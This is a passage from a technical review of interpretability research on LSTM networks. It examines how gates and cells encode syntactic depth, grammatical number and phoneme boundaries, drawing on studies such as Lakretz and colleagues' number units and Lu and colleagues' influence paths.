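Qian and colleagues also tested syntactic depth, a word's distance from the root of the sentence's grammatical tree. At each word, they averaged the activations of each kind of gate across the layer, then correlated these averages with depth in seven languages. The correlations were weak, ranging from 0.15 in Latin to 0.34 in Norwegian for forget gates and from −0.02 in English to 0.31 in Portuguese for input gates. Even the highest accounts for less than 12% of the variation.

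Qian and colleagues suggest that the correlations are weak because a word's depth depends partly on later words, which a language model has not yet seen when it reaches the word. Averaging over gates may matter as much, because gates that follow depth in opposite directions would cancel out, much as averaging hid the signal in the forecasting networks. The weak correlations are therefore little evidence about whether single gate units follow depth.

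### The number of a verb still to come

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, also trained diagnostic classifiers on each part of an LSTM, but these classifiers predicted whether the main verb of a sentence was singular or plural, which the network has to carry across several words. The LSTM was an English language model with two layers of 650 units that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had released.

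They trained the classifiers on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, none of them an attractor. They then tested the classifiers separately on sentences where the language model gave the correct verb form a higher probability and on sentences where it gave the wrong form a higher probability. The table gives the mean accuracy over the words of the test sentences, where guessing would score 0.50.

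| Part | First layer, correct sentences | Second layer, correct sentences | Second layer, wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Cells | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gates | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gates | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gates | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Here the cells score highest and the gates lowest, the reverse of the ranking Qian and colleagues found. The gap is only four or five points, and each test set had between 50 and 100 sentences, so the differences among the three gates mean little. The choice of layer matters much more, since moving from the first layer to the second adds at least 15 points for every part.

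Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the second-layer cells at each word position and tested it at all the others. On sentences the network handled correctly, classifiers trained at positions between the subject and verb worked well on one another's data, but those trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. The network seems to encode number in one form at the subject and in another, more stable form between the subject and verb.

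In sentences the model got wrong, the cells were already less informative about the subject's number at the subject itself, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, the accuracy of the two-way classifier fell below 50%. A score below chance means the classifier was picking up a signal that pointed the wrong way, probably because the attractor's number had overwritten the subject's. Giulianelli and colleagues instead take the drop to mean that the information was lost.

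### Does the current word explain the disagreement?

Gates may mostly reflect the current word, while cells hold what the network will need later. This would explain why gates did best when Qian and colleagues tested for information about the current word, and cells did best when Giulianelli and colleagues tested for information about a verb several words away. This is an inference from comparing the two papers, and neither proposes it.

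The equations give it some support, since an LSTM recomputes its gates at every step but carries the cell forward. In the worked example of "the boys near the car", the cell still holds 0.59, meaning plural, after the singular word "car". A classifier using this cell would predict the number of the verb correctly but get the number of the current word wrong.

The sentence-length result also fits, because a network has to accumulate a count. So does the pattern of classifier accuracy in the agreement study. On sentences the network handled correctly, accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and at the verb, where the current word itself shows the number. It was steadiest across the sentence for the cells and hidden activations.

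*Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading*, also by Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), gives weaker support from a study of human readers. They trained a 50-unit LSTM on a Harry Potter novel and used its state to predict the brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of the book. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the cells scored 0.862, the hidden activations 0.612 and a random baseline 0.436. The cells did much worse when the network received only the previous four or eight words.

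This suggests that cells summarise a long stretch of text. However, a plain average of the embeddings of all the words so far scored 0.817, so any slowly changing summary of the story may provide much of the advantage. The comparison also left out the gate values.

Other results fit the explanation less well. Second-layer gates predicted the verb's number with 86 or 87% accuracy, far above chance, so they also carry information from earlier words. They can get it from the previous hidden activations, which feed into every gate. Gates and cells therefore differ in how much of this information they carry.

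In the models of Qian and colleagues, the output gates revealed less about the current word than the input and forget gates did. All three kinds of gate receive the same inputs, so the difference must come from something the network learned. The output gates may be tuned more to the coming prediction than to the word just read, but neither study tests that.

The two studies also differ in network size, language and training text, and some parts may have been easier for the classifiers to use than others. Gate values stay between 0 and 1, while cell values can grow much larger, which can affect how well a simple classifier trains. A better test would take one network and use the same classifiers to predict both the current word's part of speech and whether the coming verb is singular or plural. If the explanation is right, the ranking should reverse between the two tasks.

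Qian and colleagues came close to such a test by trying to predict the part of speech of words up to two positions away from the activations at the current word. Accuracy fell with distance, but they do not say whether the cells lost information more slowly than the gates. Success on this task would not prove that the units store information, because a classifier can guess a neighbour's part of speech from the current word alone. After a determiner, for example, the next word is probably a noun or an adjective.

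### Decodable information and used information

These results show that a classifier can recover the information, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use.

A Transformer can encode the correct answer and still output a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier recovered the correct answer from a model's final layer on 73.9% of the trials where the model answered incorrectly, compared with about 2% by chance.

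*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied Transformers that count the objects in a picture. It used patching, which means replacing an activation from one run with the activation from another and checking whether the output changes. In the final layer, a classifier could recover the count from the activations for the parts of the image showing the objects, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though a classifier recovered little about the count. A low classifier score therefore doesn't prove that part of the network is unimportant.

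Decodable information can also be a tiny part of what a layer holds. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reversed the decoding test, reconstructing a speech model's activations from known properties of the speech. In a model tuned to identify speakers, classifiers could still recover phonetic information from the top layers, but that information contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. The equivalent test for gates would measure how much of the variation in their values grammar explains, which neither LSTM study does.

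Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether the network uses the information about grammatical number in its cells and hidden activations. They stopped the network just after the subject and applied their classifiers to the hidden activations and cells of both layers. They then shifted those activations slightly in the direction that moved the classifiers' prediction towards the correct number, and let the network continue. The share of original agreement sentences with the correct verb form rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense versions of the same sentences, which kept the grammar but swapped in random words, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%.

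The edit shows that the direction the classifiers found affects the network's prediction of the verb several words later. Predictions for other words hardly changed. The gain does not mean that the network became better at grammar, because the edit relied on knowing the right answer for each sentence. The classifiers trained on gates also became more accurate, although the edit did not change the gates directly. Some of the number information in the gates therefore comes from the cells and hidden activations.

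No comparable experiment tested the gates themselves, so the warning from Hupkes and colleagues about classifiers trained on gates still applies. If the cell of French unit 18 is usually near 0 at determiners, its forget gate could respond to every "le" and "la" without affecting the rest of the network. To find out, an experimenter would have to change that gate at determiners and see which predictions change.

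### Phoneme boundaries that were already in the input

Researchers have also looked for linguistic structure in the gates of speech networks, mostly at the boundaries between phonemes, which are single speech sounds such as the "b" in "bat". Wu and King (2016), in *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, trained a 256-unit LSTM layer to predict a voice's acoustic features from a description of a text, one 5-millisecond frame at a time. They averaged all 256 forget gates at each frame and found that the average peaked at phoneme boundaries. The contribution of the old cell values then fell roughly linearly through each phoneme.

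On average, this layer kept the most memory at phoneme boundaries, although one might expect the network to clear its memory when a new sound begins. Some units may still have reset there, but the average over 256 units would not show it.

Wu and King say the match is unsurprising because the boundaries were explicitly in the input. The network received 601 numbers per frame, including the phoneme's identity and the frame's position within it. A gate average that falls steadily through a phoneme could be little more than a transformed copy of the position number. The plot is therefore weak evidence that the gates learned anything about speech, although Wu and King also found that the forget gate was the only essential gate.

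Wu and King's finding about cells concerns only cell 120, which had a correlation of 0.9 with the first of the acoustic features the network had to produce. They chose it because it had the highest correlation of all 256 cells, so the figure doesn't describe a typical cell.

### Segmenting speech with the average gate

Wang, Chung and Lee (2017), in *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTM and GRU networks to reproduce recorded speech from its acoustic features, without giving them phoneme labels or boundaries. The recurrent layer they studied had 32 units. The recordings came from TIMIT, a collection of English sentences in which experts have marked every phoneme boundary.

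One method predicted phoneme boundaries from the activations of one kind of gate, averaged over all 32 units at each frame. It placed a boundary wherever the rise in this average from one frame to the next reached a local peak above a threshold. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within 20 milliseconds of a true boundary.

Scoring such predictions needs care. A program that simply places a boundary every 40 milliseconds finds 99.99% of the true ones, and 55.13% of its predictions are correct. The usual combined score, F1, is then a respectable-looking 71.07. Wang and colleagues therefore used the R-value, which penalises extra boundaries. If $P$ is the share of predictions that are correct and $R$ the share of true boundaries found, then

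$$OS = \frac{R}{P} - 1, \qquad r_1 = \sqrt{(1-R)^2 + OS^2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{-OS + R - 1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$$\text{R-value} = 1 - \frac{|r_1| + |r_2|}{2}$$

The quantity $OS$ is the proportion of surplus boundaries. For the 40-millisecond program it is about 0.81, which gives $|r_1| \approx 0.81$, $|r_2| \approx 0.58$ and an R-value of about 0.305, or 30.5 on the usual 100-point scale.

| Method | R-value on TIMIT |
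|---|---|
| LSTM forget gates, averaged | 79.15 |
| LSTM input gates, averaged | 70.75 |
| LSTM output gates, averaged | 61.97 |
| GRU update gates, averaged | 82.54 |
| GRU reset gates, averaged | 78.94 |
| Prediction error of a two-layer recurrent network | 76.02 |
| Clustering of similar neighbouring frames | 81.61 |
| A boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 |

The LSTM forget gates clearly carry information about phoneme boundaries, and the input gates carry some. The output gates do no better than placing a boundary every 80 milliseconds. The GRU update gates give the best result, but they score less than one point above simple clustering, and the LSTM forget gates score below it. Wang and colleagues report each method at its best threshold, so these scores are somewhat optimistic.

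Gate averages also improved boundary detection when combined with prediction error. The prediction error in the table comes from a network that predicts the next frame, on the assumption that speech is hardest to predict where one phoneme changes to another. Adding the average update gate to the error signal of a four-layer version raised its R-value from 76.10 to 83.16, and from 73.65 to 81.54 when noise was added to the recordings. The error signal was smooth and produced too many boundaries, while the gate signal had sharper peaks.

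All of these scores use averages over the layer. Wang and colleagues also plot the individual forget gates of the first eight units on one example utterance, where the changes line up well with the phoneme boundaries. They do not give segmentation scores for single units, so the results do not show whether a few gates account for most of the boundary signal or nearly all of them change together.

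It is also hard to tell from the direction of the change what the network does to its memory at a boundary, even when the gate marks that boundary reliably. Wang and colleagues say that the GRU gates vary over time similarly to the LSTM forget gates. But in their equations, a high update gate replaces the old state, while a high forget gate keeps it. If both averages rise at a boundary, the LSTM is keeping more of its memory there and the GRU is replacing more.

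Later work on segmentation gives a simpler account of why gates change at phoneme boundaries. Kreuk, Keshet and Adi (2020), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Phoneme Segmentation*, trained a convolutional network, which has no recurrence or LSTM gates, to tell neighbouring frames from distant ones. It scored 86.02 on TIMIT, against 83.16 for the best method of Wang and colleagues, and 79.69 on the Buckeye speech collection, against 74.83 in their own run of the gate method.

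Yang and Tang (2024) did better still in *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation*, without training a network for the purpose. They took a Mel spectrogram, which records the sound's energy in each frequency band over time, and placed a boundary wherever nearby frames differed sharply. This method scored 88.4 on TIMIT under the lenient scoring they used to compare with earlier work, and 82.8 under a stricter scoring. When they looked for similar jumps in the activations of two large speech Transformers, the lenient scores were only 71.3 for HuBERT and 74.4 for wav2vec 2.0.

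Sound often changes abruptly at phoneme boundaries. Gates depend on the current frame, so if a layer's gates respond to any sudden change in the input, their activations would peak at most boundaries without representing phonemes. The results of Wang and colleagues are compatible with this simpler explanation.

Phoneme boundaries without an abrupt change in sound would help to show whether gates track phonemes or only acoustic change. Yang and Tang mention one that spectrograms show poorly, the smooth transition from a semivowel to a vowel, as at the start of "we". If gate averages still changed there, they would reflect more than abrupt acoustic change. Wang and colleagues report a single score for all boundaries, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

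## The gates that protect grammatical number in an LSTM language model

Giulianelli and colleagues could change the verb an LSTM predicted by shifting the activations of both its layers, but their experiment did not show which of the 1,300 units carried the subject's number or what those units' gates were doing. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues investigated both questions in the same network. They switched off each unit in turn to find the ones that subject-verb agreement depended on, then plotted the cell and gate values of those units word by word.

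### The agreement task and its sentences

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained a 50-unit LSTM solely to predict from the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", whether the verb that follows should be singular or plural. Its error rate on test sentences from Wikipedia was only 0.83%. But a network given only the common nouns of each sentence had an error rate of just 4.2%. In most sentences the nouns before the verb are enough to predict its number, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a network has learned grammar. With four attractors (nouns between the subject and verb that differ in number from the subject), the full network's error rate was 17.6%, and the error rates of networks given only nouns reached 84%.

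Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM only to predict the next word. It did worse than chance on the harder sentences, and they concluded that a network needs direct training on agreement. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. Their networks predicted agreement reliably even in nonsense sentences such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously", where meaning gives no help. *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* attributes the difference to Gulordava and colleagues' better-trained language model.

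Lakretz and colleagues studied the English network from that work. The network has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and it was trained on Wikipedia text with no training specific to agreement. Units 1 to 650 are in the first layer and units 651 to 1300 are in the second.

Besides the Wikipedia sentences, they built test sentences from templates. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject ("the boy greets the guy"). Others put adverbs between the two ("the boy most probably greets", "the boy openly and deliberately greets"), or a phrase with a proper name ("the boy near Pat greets") or a common noun ("the boy near the car greets"). The longest adds an adverb after that phrase ("the boy near the car kindly greets"). They varied the number of the subject and of the other common noun independently, and generated 600 sentences for each combination. The network got a sentence right if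 it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

### Two units out of 1,300

The intact network was almost perfect when the subject was the only noun. Adding a second noun of the opposite number lowered its accuracy to 87.2% on phrases such as "the boy near the cars" and 92.0% on phrases such as "the boys near the car". Lakretz and colleagues suggest that singular subjects are harder because the English plural verb form is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you". This makes it more frequent, so a network that has lost the subject's number will tend to choose it.

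They then repeated the tests for each of the 1,300 units, with that unit's activation fixed at zero. Two units in the second layer stood out. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Words before the verb | Intact network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
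| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Zeroing unit 776 lowered the model's agreement accuracy only on sentences with a plural subject, and zeroing unit 988 lowered it only on those with a singular subject. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the plural unit and the singular unit. No other unit, when zeroed, consistently reduced accuracy on sentences with an attractor to around chance.

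The distance between subject and verb matters as well as attractors. When "openly and deliberately", which contains no noun, came between them, ablating the matching number unit still lowered the network's accuracy by 17 to 20 points. No single ablation lowered accuracy by as much as 10% on "the boy greets", "the boy probably greets" or "the boy most probably greets".

The singular unit had little effect on the Wikipedia sentences, so researchers who tested only on those would have missed it. Lakretz and colleagues cite this as a reason to use controlled sentences.

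The ablation shows that the network needs these two units, but it disables a whole unit at a time rather than holding individual gates open or shut. The evidence about gates therefore comes from plots of their values.

### Gate by gate, from the subject to the verb

Lakretz and colleagues first worked out from the LSTM equations what a unit must do to carry a subject's number past an attractor. For the singular unit and the sentence "the boy near the cars greets", the ideal sequence is as follows.

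| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate | What happens to the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | no prediction | Old content goes, and the value for "singular" enters |
| near | 1 | 0 | no prediction | It keeps its value |
| the | 1 | 0 | no prediction | It keeps its value |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 1 | It keeps its value, and the rest of the network receives it |

The pattern is much the same as in the worked example of "the boys near the car", except that the singular unit's input gate opens only for a singular subject. If the subject is "boys", that gate stays shut and the plural unit stores the number instead. So in this sequence the input gate reflects both the position of the subject and its number, while the forget gate behaves the same for either number.

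The output gate has to open at "cars", the word before the verb, because the network predicts the verb from its state after reading "cars".

The measured gates of both units, averaged over all the sentences of each type, follow this sequence with one exception. Lakretz and colleagues report that the input gate closes one step late, having dropped but not reached zero at the word right after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the car keys", for example, the verb agrees with "keys", so a gate that shut completely after "car" would keep the wrong number. With a simple subject, the delay does little harm because an attractor does not come directly after it.

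The input gate's late closing may also explain the size of the stored value. When the forget gate is 0, the new cell value is the input gate times the candidate, which cannot go below −1. But by the last word before the verb, the singular unit's average cell value is below −1. Either more negative content entered after the subject, or the forget gate did not fully clear a negative value already in the cell. If the input gate was still partly open at the next word, it could have let in more negative content, though the 2019 paper does not raise this possibility.

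Both units encode their number as a negative cell value and stay near zero for the other number. The weights from each unit to the output layer turn this negative value into higher scores for one verb form. For example, the singular unit has negative weights to singular verbs, so its negative activation raises their scores.

Suppose the singular unit's weight is −1 to "greets" and +1 to "greet" (these weights are invented). If the cell value is −1 and the output gate is fully open, the hidden activation is about −0.76. This adds 0.76 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 0.76 from the score of "greet", multiplying the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 4.6.

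This also helps to explain why each ablation affects only one number. When the subject is plural, the singular unit is already near zero, so setting it to zero changes little. When the subject is singular, setting it to zero gives it roughly the value it would have had for a plural subject, so the ablation does more than remove information. Later studies questioned the use of zero as the replacement value and traced the signal's path through the same units.

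### The syntax unit and its "remember flag"

The gates of a number unit have to change at the right words, and other units can control them. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for units whose activity tracks sentence structure.

They measured structure as syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. In their example "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are". Since words later in a sentence tend to be deeper, they selected 4,033 words across which depth and position in the sentence were uncorrelated. A linear regression on the hidden activations of all the units then explained 85% of the variation in depth on new data. Qian and colleagues had found only weak correlations with depth. Their analysis, however, used a different definition of depth and averaged each kind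 of gate over the layer, while a regression can weight every unit separately.

Lakretz and colleagues used the term "syntax units" for the few units whose regression weights were more than three standard deviations from the average. Zeroing all of them together hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than zeroing random sets of the same size. The effect was clearest for "the boy near the cars" (p < 0.001) and marginal for "the boys near the car" (p = 0.052).

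Unit 1150 was one of the syntax units with the highest weights. Its cell activation rises from the subject to the main verb and drops abruptly just afterwards. This pattern held when another verb, or two other nouns and two other verbs, came between the subject and the main verb. A unit that reset at the first verb would have dropped too early in these sentences. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that unit 1150 tracks the main subject-verb dependency. The other syntax units showed no pattern that was easy to interpret.

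They then examined the weights from unit 1150 to the gates of the two number units. They multiplied each incoming weight by the sending unit's maximum activity, then compared the result with the results for all the other incoming weights. The table gives z-scores, the number of standard deviations from the average.

| Receiving gate | Plural unit 776 | Singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
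| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. Lakretz and colleagues call this a "remember flag". When the unit turns negative at the end of the dependency, its effect on the gates reverses, which they call an "update flag". Adding 4 to a gate's sum would move the gate from 0.5 to 0.98, and subtracting 4 would move it from 0.5 to 0.02.

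The flag may also explain why the input gate closes late. The activity of unit 1150 builds up gradually over the dependency, so at the word just after the subject the signal may still be too weak to close the gate completely. Testing this would require the values of unit 1150 and the gate's other inputs at that word.

Each number unit also has positive weights to the other's gates. An active number unit has a negative value, so it pushes those gates towards 0. This mutual inhibition favours a clear signal for one number.

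The evidence that unit 1150 controls the number units' gates is strong but indirect. When Lakretz and colleagues zeroed the 1,300 units one at a time, unit 1150 did not stand out as the two number units did, and the loss from zeroing all the syntax units together could come from any of them. They also did not cut the connections from unit 1150 to the number units to see how the gates changed. A large weight shows that unit 1150 can move a gate, but the gate's value also depends on hundreds of other inputs. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, later described these connections as shown to be crucial for writing and erasing number, a stronger claim than the 2019 experiments support. The analysis of connections also covered only the forget and input gates, so it does not explain what opens the output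 gate just before the verb.

### Ten units that follow the latest noun

Agreement between neighbouring words survived the ablation of any single unit, so the network had to encode the subject's number elsewhere too. To find where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell singular from plural subjects using the network's activity at the subject. They then tested it at each of the other words in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets". Their score is the probability that the classifier ranks a singular and a plural sentence in the right order. It is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for one that always ranks them in the wrong order.

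Classifiers that used the cell of either number unit scored high throughout. A classifier that used all the cells except those two scored fairly high up to the second "the", then fell to zero around "cars". A score of zero means that number was still easy to read from these cells, but it was the wrong noun's number. This supports the view that the classifiers of Giulianelli and colleagues fell below chance on the same network because the attractor's number had overwritten the subject's.

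Ten individual units in the second layer behaved this way. Their weights to the output layer separate singular from plural verbs, like those of the two long-range number units, but their cells switch to the number of each new noun. Lakretz and colleagues call them short-range number units. Zeroing all ten made the network worse on the easy sentences than zeroing random groups of the same size (p < 0.01), whether or not the two long-range units were also zeroed.

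The short-range units may also cause some of the network's mistakes. Lakretz and colleagues informally observed that the long-range units almost always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb. They left the interaction between the two groups for later work.

The ablation results suggest that the network has other sources of number information. When the singular unit is set to zero, both the short-range units and the frequency of English verb forms favour a plural verb after phrases like "the boy near the cars". With no other information, the network should have chosen the plural almost every time, but it chose the singular for 54.2% of the sentences. The plural unit may be one source, because its inactivity is a sign that the subject was singular.

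### The same gates in 20 Italian networks

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the search in Italian. They used the Italian network of Gulordava and colleagues and 19 others that they trained on the same text with different random starting weights. Their basic test used sentences of the same form as before, such as "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce" ("The boy next to the woman knows").

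In the Italian network of Gulordava and colleagues, no single-unit ablation reduced accuracy to chance. Unit 815 had the largest effect: zeroing it lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects with a plural attractor. The researchers therefore ranked the units by their individual effects and removed them cumulatively.

With plural subjects, average accuracy over the 20 networks fell to chance after two removals, and every network reached chance after fewer than four. Further removals lowered average accuracy to about 10%, so the damaged networks were choosing the singular about 90% of the time. They seem to default to the singular, and the number units mainly override that default.

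The best-ranked unit had the same gate and cell dynamics in 19 of the 20 networks. Its input gate peaked at the subject and then closed, and its forget gate stayed high until the verb. In seven of the networks, however, a single unit encoded both singular and plural. Unit 815's cell state, for example, is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Its input gate opens for both, so only the candidate value distinguishes them. In units that store only the plural, the input gate opens only for plural subjects. Whether an input gate encodes number therefore varies between networks that behave alike.

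The networks handled grammatical gender in a similar way. In "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("The boy next to the woman is short"), the adjective has to be masculine to agree with "ragazzo". Removing three units lowered accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and to 52% for feminine subjects with a masculine attractor, so neither gender was the default.

Lakretz and colleagues speculate that gates encourage this kind of specialisation, much as Radford and colleagues had conjectured about the sentiment neuron. Neither group tested the idea.

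The Italian study did not look for syntax units because the researchers lacked the language resources. They assume that similar units control the gates in Italian. The 2019 paper reports in a footnote that its key findings held for English networks with other starting weights and settings, without specifying which ones.

### Two subjects at once

If one or two units store the subject's number, the network should have trouble when a second subject appears before the first one's verb. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the number units should store the number of "boy" until "knows". They are then unavailable for "farmer", whose verb comes after the plural noun "fathers". Short-range units cannot help, since they switch to the number of the latest noun.

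Lakretz and colleagues tested this with four constructions. In the successive ones, the first subject's verb comes before the second subject. In the nested ones, the second subject and its verb, called the embedded verb, come between the first subject and its verb.

| Construction | Example, translated from Italian | Predicted, main verb | Predicted, embedded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-Successive | The son says that the boy loves | good | good |
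| Long-Successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | good | good |
| Short-Nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | good | no prediction |
| Long-Nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | good | poor |

The Italian network made almost no errors on the successive constructions. The hidden activation of unit 815 returned to around zero after "says" and then took on the number of the second subject. In the nested constructions, it held the number of the main subject until the main verb, even when the embedded subject and verb had the opposite number.

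The network did worse than chance on the embedded verb of the Long-Nested sentences when the two subjects differed in number. The paper attributes this to the stored number of the main subject, which also determined the number of the embedded verb. On the embedded verb of the Short-Nested sentences, the network made many errors but stayed above chance, as expected if the short-range units were handling it.

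This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers predicted the failure from what they knew about the units before they looked for it. But the failure does not always single out the number units as the cause. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, ran an English version on the English LSTM. The LSTM and four GPT-2 Transformers all fell below chance on the embedded verb in sentences like "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds". Both "keys" and "cabinets" are plural, so the long-range and short-range units would both favour the wrong verb.

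One English result also fits the account poorly. On the Short-Nested sentences, the English LSTM made errors on the main verb more than 20% of the time, a higher rate than on the embedded verb. The Italian network showed the reverse pattern, as expected if number units reliably protect the main subject's number.

A single LSTM unit can encode the grammatical numbers of several subjects at once. In their review, Lakretz and colleagues describe such a unit in a network they trained on an artificial language with deeper nesting. The unit encoded the numbers at different scales of activity. Smaller differences in activity are more vulnerable to noise, so errors should still increase with depth. None of the networks they trained on such languages generalized well to sentences with deeper nesting than their training data.

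### The human comparison

To see whether people have a similar limit, Lakretz and colleagues tested 61 Italian-speaking psychology students on the same four constructions. The students read sentences one word at a time, at two words per second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Some sentences contained a verb with the wrong number, as in "the brother that the student welcome loves the farmers". The researchers counted an error each time a student failed to report a wrong verb.

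Based on the network, the researchers predicted that people would make more errors on the embedded verb than on the main verb when the two subjects differed in number. The results confirmed this for both nested constructions, although the main verb is always farther from its subject. They also predicted that the difference in number would cause more errors when the embedded verb was farther from its own subject. People did make more errors in that case, but the extra effect was not statistically significant. On the embedded verb of the Long-Nested sentences, people performed just above chance (p = 0.028), while the network performed below it.

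Differences between the two tests could affect this comparison. The network had to choose a verb form before the verb appeared, while the students judged a verb they had already seen. The students also had 40 practice trials at the start of each session and feedback after every trial, and the network had neither. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a test in which a large language model did receive examples, either two or eight sentences, and outperformed people on almost all nested constructions.

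Lakretz, Dehaene and King also make a prediction about sentences with two levels of nesting, such as "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away". The long-range units could carry the number of "dog" and the short-range units that of "mouse", which would leave no units to carry the number of "cat". The middle verb, "chased", should therefore cause the most errors. Networks trained on the artificial language did make the most errors on middle verbs. English speakers also tend to accept sentences that lack the middle verb, such as "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack".

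The explanation is incomplete even for the English LSTM. Its error rate was 22% higher on sentences like "The boy that the mother likes is smiling" than on sentences like "The boy that she likes is smiling". People also find the pronoun version easier. Both sentences have the same nesting and the same number of subjects, so the difference must come from something other than how many grammatical numbers the units have to store.

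## Later tests of the agreement findings in LSTMs

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) traced the route that the subject's number takes to the verb, using the same English network and sentences as Lakretz and colleagues. Lakretz and colleagues had found the network's two number units by zeroing whole units and had learned about the gates from plots, but neither method traces that route.

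### Splitting the subject's influence into paths

The method is a form of gradient attribution that explains the difference between the scores of the correct and wrong verb forms. To isolate the effect of the subject's number, Lu and colleagues treat the point halfway between the embeddings of, say, "boy" and "boys" as a noun without number. They move the subject's embedding in small steps from this neutral point to its real value, compute the gradient of the score difference at each step and average the gradients, which makes the result less dependent on the gradient at a single point. Multiplying the average by the total change in the embedding gives the amount that the subject's number adds to the score difference in favor of the correct verb.

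They then split this total with the chain rule from calculus, which says that the influence of an input on an output is a sum over all the routes between them. Each route contributes the product of the derivatives along it:

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod_{n_1 \to n_2} \frac{\partial n_2}{\partial n_1}$$

Here $q$ is the correct verb's lead, $x$ is the subject's embedding, and $n_1 \to n_2$ is one step of a path. The nodes are the forget gates, input gates, output gates, candidate values, cells and hidden activations of each layer at each word.

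In "the boy greets", the subject's number can pass through each layer via the forget gate, the input gate, the candidate value or the output gate, so two layers give 4 × 4 = 16 paths. Each extra word multiplies the number of paths, because the signal can stay in the cell or leave through the hidden activations and re-enter through any gate.

The same path had the most positive attribution in every type of sentence. It runs from the subject through the first layer's candidate values, cells and hidden activations to the second layer's candidate values and cells. It then continues through the second-layer cells from word to word until it goes to the output layer. The table gives this path's share of all the positive attribution from the subject.

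| Words before the verb | Number of paths | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy(s) | 16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| the boy(s) near the car(s) | 6,946 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| the boy(s) near the car(s) kindly | 41,561 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Even a share of 0.03 is more than a thousand times what each path would get from an equal split. But in the longest sentences, at least 93% of the positive attribution lies on other paths, which Lu and colleagues do not identify. Some of it probably runs through input gates, since each number unit's input gate opened for only one grammatical number in the earlier plots. Lu and colleagues expect the main path's share to keep shrinking in longer sentences, until the network relies mostly on rough heuristics.

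The path is also less dominant for plural subjects, where it had more attribution than a randomly chosen path in 91 to 93% of comparisons, compared with practically all of them for singular subjects. So it probably contributes little in some sentences with plural subjects, or even favours the wrong verb.

### Gates on a path that goes around them

A path runs through a gate when the subject's number changes the gate's value and this change then affects the verb. The main path contains no such step, yet gates still determine how strong it is. For one LSTM unit, the derivatives along the path are

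$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial \tilde{c}_t} = i_t, \qquad \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = f_t, \qquad \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial c_t} = o_t\,(1-\tanh^2 c_t)$$

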